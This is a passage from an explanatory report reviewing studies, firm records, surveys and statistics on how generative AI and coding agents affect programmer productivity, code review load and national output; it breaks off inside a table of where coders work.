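*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates of productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025, ten of them randomised trials. Some studies measured time and others counted commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of results within a group.

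The pooled effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average programmer using AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it. This effect can't be directly converted into a percentage of time saved.

| Setting | Pooled effect (g) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 0.19 | No |
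| Open-source projects | 0.01 | No |

The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies. Short, well-defined laboratory tasks involve little coordination and no old code to understand, so larger gains there are unsurprising. The company result comes from only three studies and is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

Effects also differed widely between studies. Based on Maier and colleagues' estimate of that variation, true effects in different settings could range from about −0.6 to 1.25, or from a clear slowdown to a very large gain. Studies with a lower risk of bias had a smaller average effect (0.08, against 0.50 for the rest), but a difference that size could be due to chance.

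Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled estimate stayed stable as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This is weak evidence, because a running average that includes every older study responds slowly to new ones, and the series ends in 2025, before most research on agents could appear.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, while a typical study used about five. Two studies can therefore reach different answers without contradicting each other.

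### From a timed task to a firm's output

Most of these experiments timed tasks lasting minutes or hours, and even the longer company trials counted intermediate steps in making a product. METR included the time programmers spent responding to reviewers, but not the reviewers' own time. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) find in the work records of 718 firms that reviews take longer after firms adopt agents, so the omitted time could be large.

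Shared reviewers can also distort a trial inside a company. If programmers with AI submit more code, their colleagues may spend more time reviewing it and less time reviewing code from the group without AI. That group then finishes fewer tasks than it would have without the trial, so the difference between the groups overstates the company's total gain.

Most trials end too early to measure maintenance costs. Peng and colleagues did not assess the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. Some of the additional lines may have been useful tests or extra features, but someone has to maintain all of them.

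Trials with set tasks also don't measure changes in what programmers choose to build. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the increase in value. Suppose a programmer normally fixes ten bugs in a 40-hour week. AI cuts the time for each from four hours to three, and the programmer uses the ten hours saved to build five data dashboards. Each dashboard takes two hours with AI instead of 20 and is worth 80% as much as a bug fix.

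| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 40 hours ÷ 30 hours | 1.33 times |
| Speed on new mix of tasks | 140 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3.5 times |
| Value of the week's work | 14 ÷ 10, counting a repair as 1 | 1.4 times |

The programmer could truthfully claim to work 3.5 times as fast, while the employer receives 40% more value. Of the three measures, value is the closest to output in the productivity statistics, but timing the work can't measure it, because value depends on whether anyone wants the dashboards.

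## What records of software work show

GitHub stores the date and author of every commit, pull request and release, and app stores publish counts of ratings or downloads. These records cover months of ordinary work, including code review by colleagues and projects that programmers choose themselves, which timed trials mostly miss. But programmers also choose when to start using AI, and they may start because they have something new to build. The new project may then explain part of any rise in their activity.

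### Matching adopters with developers from the year before

Demirer and colleagues tried to remove that part by pairing each adopter with a comparison developer. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use. They dated each person's first use of a tool from usage or subscription records, or from traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. The comparison developers never adopted the tool, had made a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Requiring a pull request makes it likely that both developers were in a busy spell.

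The one-year gap deals with hidden AI use. By 2025 many developers who showed no public sign of using AI may have used it privately, so comparing against them would have understated the tools' effect. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of the tools.

Suppose an adopter's weekly commits rise from 10 to 24, or 140%, and the comparison developer's rose from 10 to 12, or 20%, a year earlier. The estimated effect is the difference, 120%. Demirer and colleagues rely on the average for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because activity often jumps when people first try a new tool and soon falls back.

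To see how much of the burst might last, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits rose by 14% among people who started paying for GitHub Pro, a subscription with extra features for teamwork, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Commits rose by 23% among people who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Supervised coding agents raised commits by 109%, so ordinary enthusiasm for a new tool probably explains only a small part of the rise.

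### From commits to releases

The table shows the estimated gains at each stage of producing software, with Docker for comparison.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | All three AI tools | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% | 23% |
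| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% | 12% |

Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the gain to about 140%, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to about 180%. Together, the three tools raised the number of projects by only about 50% and releases by about 30%. The figure for releases includes no separate effect from unsupervised agents, which cannot issue a release themselves.

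The combined figures are sums of effects on different people. The autocomplete estimate comes from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from developers who started using agents in 2025. Adding them assumes that agents help developers who already have autocomplete as much as those who don't.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentage gains, not the rise in total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The difference matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained most. With supervised agents, their commits rose by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits puts the combined gain from all three tools at roughly 100%.

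The estimate for releases covers only about 12% of the agent users in the estimate for commits. Demirer and colleagues dropped anyone who had issued no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This excludes people who used an agent to publish their first program, so the true gain could be larger than the estimate.

A more serious doubt comes from Docker, whose users issued 12% more releases, compared with 10% for users of autocomplete and 20% for users of supervised agents. The gap of about 8 points between Docker and supervised agents has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Docker may itself help people publish software, in which case subtracting its effect would be a mistake. Still, the evidence that AI increased releases is much weaker than the evidence that it increased commits.

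Demirer and colleagues regard their 36% rise in commits with autocomplete as consistent with randomised trials at three companies, in which Cui and colleagues found a 26% rise in completed tasks. However, the trials measured tasks by counting pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues' GitHub estimate for pull requests is only 11%. The trials' margin of error is wide enough to include 11%, so the two results are compatible, but they agree less closely than the comparison with commits suggests.

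### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete directly affects only the writing of code, so any gain at a later stage must have passed through the stages in between. They started with the 228% rise in lines of code and used the CES formula to calculate how much of it would remain at each later stage. An elasticity of 0.25 and a weight on code of 0.75 best fit the observed gains.

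| Stage | Observed gain from autocomplete | Gain the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The fit is good for a formula with two adjustable numbers, but the calculation assumes both numbers are the same at every stage. It also attributes the whole fall from 228% to 10% to scarce human effort, though some of the fall may come from AI writing longer code to do the same job.

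The gains among people who take up Docker shrink in much the same way, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, although Docker doesn't write code. People who take up a new tool may often be starting a new project, which adds many lines long before it produces a release. The same could be true of people who took up autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and its results suggestive, and 0.25 is best read as illustrating how a weak link could produce these numbers.

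The formula is much less accurate for agents. Assuming that supervised agents only increase the lines of code produced, it predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but Demirer and colleagues observed increases of 109% and 20%. They conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, for instance by preparing pull requests. If that is right, the gap between code written and software released should narrow as agents take on more of the process.

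### Agents added to earlier AI tools

The gains from successive AI tools may not add up. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that did not. In 401 projects with no earlier trace of AI, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, such as Cursor, commits rose by only 3% and added lines fell by 6%.

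This suggests that a second AI tool adds less than the first, so the 180% total could be too high for someone who uses all three kinds. But the evidence is limited. The estimate for projects with AI editors is compatible with anything from a 14% fall in commits to a 23% rise. Those projects were more popular and received more pull requests, so their maintainers may have been slower to accept changes for reasons unrelated to earlier AI use. Some of the editors already contained agents, which would leave less for another agent to add.

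Agarwal and colleagues also found that code complexity, an automatic score of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in projects new to AI and by 43% in the others. Complexity had begun to differ from that of the comparison projects before some of the agents arrived, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. If they did cause most of it, future programmers will need more time to change that code, which will offset part of today's gain.

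*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* examines 5,346 developers around their first public commit with Claude Code. Before adoption, they made about 11 commits a month. They made 35 more than expected in the month of adoption, 21 more the next month and 12 more the month after. The number of programming languages they used rose from about 0.9 a month to 3.4 before falling back.

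Much of this burst may come from the choice of project. A developer may install Claude Code because they have decided to write a phone app in an unfamiliar language, and the app and the tool then appear in the records together. Alexander Quispe and Kevin Xu, who wrote the paper and have ties to GitHub or its owner Microsoft, therefore describe their results as associations. The spread into new languages still suggests a benefit that speed trials miss. A programmer who can supervise work in an unfamiliar language can take on projects that previously needed someone else.

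Heavy use of agents was still rare in mid-2025. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) studied 2,361 popular projects that had received at least one pull request from an agent. The typical project received only one or two in three months. Averages from that period therefore depend heavily on a few enthusiastic users.

### New apps and the people who use them

A release adds little to output if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new programs in four marketplaces.

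| Marketplace | Before agents became common | Spring or mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | about 42,000, after years of decline | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 in 2023 | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge | – | no acceleration |

The rise in Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, began in 2024, before agents became common. Autocomplete may have been enough for such simple programs.

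For the three marketplaces with usage data, Demirer and colleagues measured how much each month's new programs were used in their first three months. They counted downloads for Google and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. The total stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

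One explanation is poor quality. Agents make it easy to publish a program, but they may do less to help its maker test it, improve it and work out what people want. People with weak ideas, who would once have given up, can now publish apps in the app store.

The other explanation is that users can't find the new apps or have no time for them. Search results and recommendations have room for only a few apps, and people don't spend more time on their phones just because the store has more to offer, so even good apps would compete for a fixed amount of attention. Users also take time to discover apps, and the data include barely a year of apps released since coding agents came into use.

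Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, and the difference matters for productivity. Better agents could solve a quality problem. But if users' attention is the limit, even excellent agents would produce many more apps while people would not use apps much more, although users could still benefit by switching to better apps.

Demirer and colleagues argue that the growing share of unused apps rules out this last benefit. This seems too strong, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be a larger number. Suppose monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 70,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number of apps that found an audience would still rise from 8,400 to 9,800. Flat total use also can't show whether people value an hour with a new app more than an hour with the old one.

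App stores cover only a small part of the software industry. A bank's payment system or a hospital's scheduling program usually appears neither in an app store nor in public code. In Microsoft's records for November 2025, only 24% of the people using GitHub's unsupervised agents could be identified from public projects. Demirer and colleagues could see 73% of the agent use by this 24%. They know much less about the other 76%, who used the agents only on private code and may be more likely to do paid work.

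### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

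Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month whose AI use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and continued to rise with use. By April 2026, their main estimate of the gain was 46%.

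The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at about the same time in early 2026, even among people with no recorded AI use. Some of those people were using AI, since 36 of the 113 apparent non-users had opened a pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Better models and automatic reviewers could also have helped everyone at once. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

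Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain, because very few non-users were left for comparison by 2026 and those few were also producing more.

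The records show little sign that engineers split changes into more pull requests to meet targets. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall, which could mean that developers were clearing old faults or that AI was creating new ones.

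Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller estimate is compatible with no gain. METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed programmers down, also used old projects that the programmers knew well. Much of the software that large companies depend on is old, so results from new projects may overstate the gains those companies can expect.

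The AI tools remained cheap compared with engineers. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If AI caused the whole increase of 23 pull requests a month, April's spending comes to about $37 per additional pull request, excluding the cost of review. If AI caused only a 46% increase, it comes to about $61 per additional pull request.

He and colleagues had no release records, so they could not see how many of the extra changes reached customers or what customers would pay for them. They consider the company a nearly ideal setting for AI and its results an upper limit for the industry.

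### Review as a bottleneck

At this company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

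These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. The number with written comments from a reviewer rose by about two-thirds, so people did more careful reviewing overall. The number without such comments roughly quadrupled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The slowest tenth of the company's pull requests took longer and longer in 2025, reaching 66 hours or more from first commit to completion. The delays then shortened, mainly because fewer pull requests went through careful review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume.

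Skipping review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Pull requests that reversed earlier changes rose by 40% per developer, but all pull requests rose by 80%, so reversals became a smaller share. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, a reversal happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Security flaws and maintenance problems can go unnoticed for years, especially if fewer people read the code.

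Other evidence suggests that many organisations have the same problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI for more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and review took 91% longer. AI may not have caused these differences, since heavy users may differ from other teams in many ways. But the gap between 98% and 21% is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures output by counting pull requests.

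Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* As writing code took less effort, agreeing on requirements and coordinating with colleagues took up a more visible share of the work, and checking the agents' output became a larger task. Some teams were accumulating code faster than anyone could understand it.

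Automatic review could relieve the shortage. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI reviewers improved speed and quality, though the volume of code led to fatigue and superficial checks. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Whether dropping human review raises productivity depends on how many faults the automatic checks miss and how much harm those faults do. A company that saves an hour of review on each of 100 changes still loses time overall if one missed fault takes 200 hours to repair.

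Better models could also produce code that needs less checking. Among the earliest users of Claude Code in Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Copilot's autocomplete users in 2022, whose model did not change, had no such rise. This is fairly good evidence that better models increase the amount of code people write, but it does not show that more of the code gets through review.

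He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users, relative to non-users, after three model releases. This conflicts with the Claude Code result less than it seems, because their test could not detect improvements that reached everyone, and only 36 developers still had a month without recorded AI use after the last release. The GitHub activity data end in March 2026 and the company's in April, so neither set of records can show whether later models have eased the bottleneck.

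### Rewrites of whole programs

A report on one project is a different kind of evidence from records of thousands of developers. In a hypothetical example, a company uses agents to rewrite a 500,000-line program in another programming language. One engineer supervises the agents, the job takes two weeks, and the AI bill is $100,000. The engineer estimates that five people would have needed 18 months to do it by hand.

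A single case can establish that agents are able to rewrite half a million lines of working software in two weeks. But cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. The company would also have no reason to repeat the rewrite without AI, so the estimate that this would take 18 months would remain an informed guess.

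Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. This comparison matters because one supervisor could not check every line in two weeks. Reading the whole program at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 hours. A team building a new product has no finished version to compare with, and must still find out what its customers want.

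The time saved is also a poor measure of the value created. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, five of them working for 18 months would cost the company $1.5 million. With agents, the AI bill and the supervisor's two weeks come to about $108,000. If the company would have paid for the rewrite anyway, it saves about $1.4 million. If it would have kept the old software rather than pay $1.5 million, the rewrite is worth less than that to it, and the gain is the value of the faster or more reliable program minus the $108,000.

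## What firms and workers report

Records of code changes don't show what a firm earns from the code. Executives know what their firm sold, what it spent and how many people it employed, but most surveys ask them about AI in general. Their answers therefore combine the effects of coding agents with those of chatbots and everything else the firm calls AI.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Most had seen little effect so far, according to Briefly's *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) reports that 70% of the firms used AI and 80% saw no effect on productivity. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* puts the share reporting no effect on employment or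 productivity over three years at nearly 90%.

Average productivity can rise even if most firms see no effect. If AI raised productivity by 5% at one firm in five and did nothing at the others, the average gain would be 1%, and the national gain would be larger if those firms were large. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That would be about two-thirds of the 0.7-point pickup in US growth since 2022, but the executives were forecasting future gains, and the pickup has already happened.

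### Perceived gains and revenue per worker

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked each one how much AI had changed output per worker at the firm in 2025. The average answer was a gain of 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and its number of employees, and calculated a second figure from the answers:

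implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

This came to only 0.6%. If an executive says that AI raised output per worker by 3% but hardly changed revenue or employment, the firm counts as 3% in the first average and close to zero in the second.

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain in revenue per worker | 0.6% | 1.8% |
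| Part of the implied gain not due to added capital | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Baslandze and colleagues describe the gap as one between perceived and measured productivity. But the "measured" figure also depends on executives' estimates, since a firm's accounts don't show which sales resulted from AI. The answers were also coarse, because executives chose from ranges. The researchers counted a answer of 1% to 5% as 3%, for example, and "little to no change" as zero. At least three-quarters of the firms had no implied gain in 2025, which is consistent with the results of *Firm Data on AI*.

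Implied productivity gains in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. For 2026, executives in finance and high-skill services expected gains of more than 2%. The high-skill group includes hospitals, schools and estate agents as well as software companies, so there is no separate figure for the firms that use coding agents most.

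The researchers' main explanation for the gap is delayed revenue. A firm may use AI to develop a product in 2025 and start selling it in 2026. In all four industry groups, the gain executives perceived in 2025 was about equal to the implied gain they expected for 2026, as it would be if revenue lagged by a year.

The match is suggestive, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. An executive who overrates AI could overstate both this year's productivity and next year's sales. The executives' forecasts of total sales have been fairly accurate, but they can forecast total sales without knowing how much AI will contribute. Repeating the survey after 2026 could test the delay explanation. If the implied gain for 2026 were 0.6% again, delay would look much less likely.

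Falling prices could also cause the gap. Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, argued in an interview that whatever AI makes abundant will probably lose value (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). If prices fall as fast as output rises, revenue per worker stays the same, and the executives' perception is closer to the truth than the revenue figure. The revenue figure is the better guide if the executives misjudge AI's effect, as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

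### Why revenue gains can mislead

Baslandze and colleagues also used growth accounting, with revenue in place of value added, to split the implied gain into capital deepening and a remainder they call revenue-based TFP. Capital deepening accounted for about 15% of the gain.

Capital plays a small role partly because of how firms pay for AI. In 2026, small firms expected to spend 64% of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and large firms 55%. Accountants treat this spending as a running cost, so it adds nothing to the firm's recorded capital, and the data centres behind the subscriptions belong to other companies.

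Revenue-based TFP differs from efficiency because revenue includes the cost of whatever the firm buys. When the hypothetical software firm bought a coding agent and sold more software, its revenue per hour rose by 17%, but its value added per hour rose by only 12.5%. Revenue-based TFP can also rise because a firm charges more or wins customers from a competitor. If it wins customers from a competitor, the competitor's revenue per worker falls and national output may not change.

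The implied gains were concentrated among firms with commercial aims. Among firms that invested in AI, those that considered product development a very important reason for investing had implied gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, and so did those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted more efficient production perceived gains 1.1 points higher, but their implied gains were no higher. The survey cannot separate the effect of better products, which are a real gain for the economy, from that of better marketing, which may only move sales from one firm to another.

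Cutting jobs would also raise revenue per worker. The executives' answers imply almost no effect on employment in 2025 and a fall of about 0.4% across the economy in 2026. That is roughly 500,000 jobs, with a 95% interval from 78,000 to 925,000. About a fifth of the economy-wide productivity gain the executives expected for 2026 would therefore come from employing fewer people.

Most of these firms use AI lightly. The median firm had 118 employees, and the median AI budget for 2026 was $35,000. A firm of that size with that budget would spend about $300 per employee a year, whereas the software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code alone. The executives' answers are therefore good evidence about AI at ordinary firms in 2025, but not about what heavy use of coding agents can do.

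### What companies tell investors

Executives of listed companies also discuss productivity on earnings calls, where they present results to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US firms between 2000 and 2025. It searched for words related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and used a language model to classify the sentences.

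IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that AI appeared in 1.5% of sentences about productivity in the last quarter of 2022 and in 15.6% three years later. About 95% of the AI sentences concerned future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. Fewer than one productivity sentence in a hundred therefore described a gain that AI had already brought.

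Lichtenberg reports that the 95% share has held steady since 2023. If early adopters were now earning delayed revenue, one might expect them to talk more about gains they had already achieved. But new adopters describing new plans could hide such a shift, and the transcripts end in 2025, before most firms had much experience with coding agents.

Executives have a reason to sound optimistic in front of investors, so their spending is more informative than their predictions. Aakash Kalyani, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg that firms that speak well of AI have also increased investment and research, a link the team had not found in 2024. This shows that the firms believe in AI enough to spend money on it, but not that the investment has paid off.

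### From hours saved to a national estimate

Workers can report something that their employers often cannot see, which is how long a task would have taken without AI. Three economists, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, use such reports to estimate AI's effect on national productivity. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the same survey questions in the United States and six European countries, and their US figures from early 2026 show how the first steps work:

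1. They asked workers whether they had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. In the United States, 37.1% had.
2. They asked those users how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The average answer was equal to 6.1% of the hours they worked.
3. They counted everyone else's saving as zero. Across all workers, the saving was 0.371 × 6.1% = 2.3% of hours.

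In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), economists used a standard model of national production to estimate how time savings affect output. Using time savings, hours and wages from their November 2024 survey, they estimated that saving 1.4% of hours raised productivity by 1.1%. They updated the estimate in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). With savings of 1.6% of hours, the estimated gain since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was up to 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

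The gain in output is smaller than the saving in hours because labour is only one input to production. In a simplified calculation, the saved hours count as additional labour, and the amount of equipment and buildings stays fixed. If workers receive 65% of national income, 1.6% more labour raises output by about 0.65 × 1.6% = 1.0%. The published figure is higher, probably because the model also uses wages. AI users tend to earn more than other workers, so each hour they save adds more to the estimate.

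The survey has continued since then. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the latest results.

| | Third quarter of 2024, approximately | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If hours saved still convert to output at the 2025 rate, saving 2.2% of hours implies a total productivity gain of about 1.8% since ChatGPT's release. The rise in the share of hours saved from 1.6% to 2.2% would have added about 0.5% to productivity in just under two years, or less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

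*Mind the Gap* reports average savings of 1.4% of hours in the six European countries and 2.3% in the United States. The researchers infer that AI has raised labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe, depending on the European country. This is based on counting 1% of hours saved as 1% more productivity. With the conversion rate from their own national estimate, the difference would be about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

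### What the estimate says about coding

According to the St. Louis Fed post, workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI in nearly 12% of their hours in November 2024 and saved 2.5% of their time. If that saving applied to all software work, and software is 2% of GDP, Hulten's rule gives a national gain of 0.05%. Nearly all of the 1.1% estimate must therefore have come from other work. Even in *Mind the Gap*, the most common uses were writing messages, looking up facts, and interpreting or summarising text.

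Those computer workers answered the survey before supervised agents arrived in early 2025, and the survey is also poorly suited to measuring agents. Its longest answer for time saved is "more than 4 hours", which the researchers count as five. If the 46% gain that He and colleagues estimated meant that a developer did 46% more work in a 40-hour week, the same work would take about 18 more hours without AI, but the survey would record five. It could therefore miss most of the time agents save heavy users, although few workers outside software are likely to save that much.

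Surveys of workers also provide a check on estimates that use conversation logs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares logs with a survey in which workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked which ones they did and which they did with AI. The survey results agreed poorly with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and the logs agreed poorly with one another. The software that classifies conversations usually doesn't know the user's job. It put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations that list this as a task.

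Some tasks, including designing computer systems and applications, appear too often in the logs. This error should affect Anthropic's national estimate less, because the estimate does not weight tasks by their number of conversations. Misclassified conversations could still push some tasks over the estimate's cutoff of 200 conversations and keep others below it.

### Whether saved time becomes output

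The national estimate assumes that workers use the time they save to produce something of similar value. According to the St. Louis Fed post, they may instead take it as leisure at work, especially if their employer doesn't know how much faster they have become. Official statistics would then show no change in output or hours. If workers took half of the saved time as leisure, a gain of 1.8% would shrink to about 0.9%.

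Employers are more likely to use the time saved if they know about the tools. In early 2026, 42% of US employees in the *Mind the Gap* survey had an employer that encouraged AI use and provided AI tools. Another 44% received no encouragement, tools or training. Some evidence suggests that firms do use this time. In a survey for the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, firms in the bank's region said AI was helping them produce more with their existing staff, though this is again their own judgement.

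Another problem is that the question covers all the work people did with AI, which may include work they would never have done without it, like the hypothetical programmer's data dashboards. The five-hour limit keeps extreme answers from distorting the average, but the survey still counts an hour saved on an unnecessary report the same as an hour saved on an essential one.

Bick and colleagues compared their results with eight experiments in which AI raised productivity by 31% on average. In *Mind the Gap*, users saved 0.6 hours for each hour they spent using AI, almost twice that average. The latest US survey figures imply a saving of only about 0.35 hours, much closer to the experiments. The estimated saving evidently depends on how researchers estimate the time people spend using AI. Two of the eight experiments tested GitHub Copilot, but METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers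 down, was not included. The comparison makes the reported savings plausible but doesn't show how accurate they are.

### Danish employment records

Official records provide data on pay and hours without relying on workers' own estimates. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to Danish employment records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where AI could do much of the work. According to Imas's summary of their 2026 paper, they compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted AI and those who didn't. They found no effect on earnings, recorded hours or wages two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

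Many of these workers were at firms that provided both a chatbot and training. At those firms, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. US users report saving 6% of their time. If users in this study had saved as much, and their pay had risen or their hours had fallen in proportion, the study would have detected the change.

Output may have risen despite this result. Suppose an accounting firm's staff handle 5% more clients in the same hours for the same pay. Output per worker rises by 5%, but the gain doesn't appear in records of pay and hours because it goes to the firm's owners, or to its clients if the firm cuts its fees. Pay also often responds slowly to productivity, so two years may be too short to see a change. About 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on new tasks, some of which involved checking AI's work or fitting AI into existing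 procedures, so part of the saved time may have gone into using AI itself.

To test directly whether AI raises output, researchers would need records of each firm's sales, purchases and hours before and after it adopted AI, and the same records for similar firms that did not adopt it. For coding agents, the records would also have to run well past 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard's results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

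## What industry statistics show

Statistical agencies collect data on firms' sales, purchases and hours worked, and publish the totals by industry. If coding agents have raised output per hour, the gain should be largest in the industries that employ many programmers. But no industry in the statistics closely matches software, and most programmers work outside software companies.

### Where programmers appear in the statistics

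US agencies classify a workplace by its main product, so a programmer at a bank counts as a bank worker. Companies that sell finished programs count as software publishers, which belong to the information sector along with data centres, telephone companies, broadcasters and newspapers. Companies that write programs to order belong to computer systems design, which is part of professional and technical services.

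In the Federal Reserve staff paper *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) counted where coders worked in 2022. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US workers.

| Industry | Coders as a share of its workers | Share of all US coders |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 45% | 32.6% |
| Software publishers | 36% | 1.1% |
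| Data processing and hosting | 33% | 0.9% |
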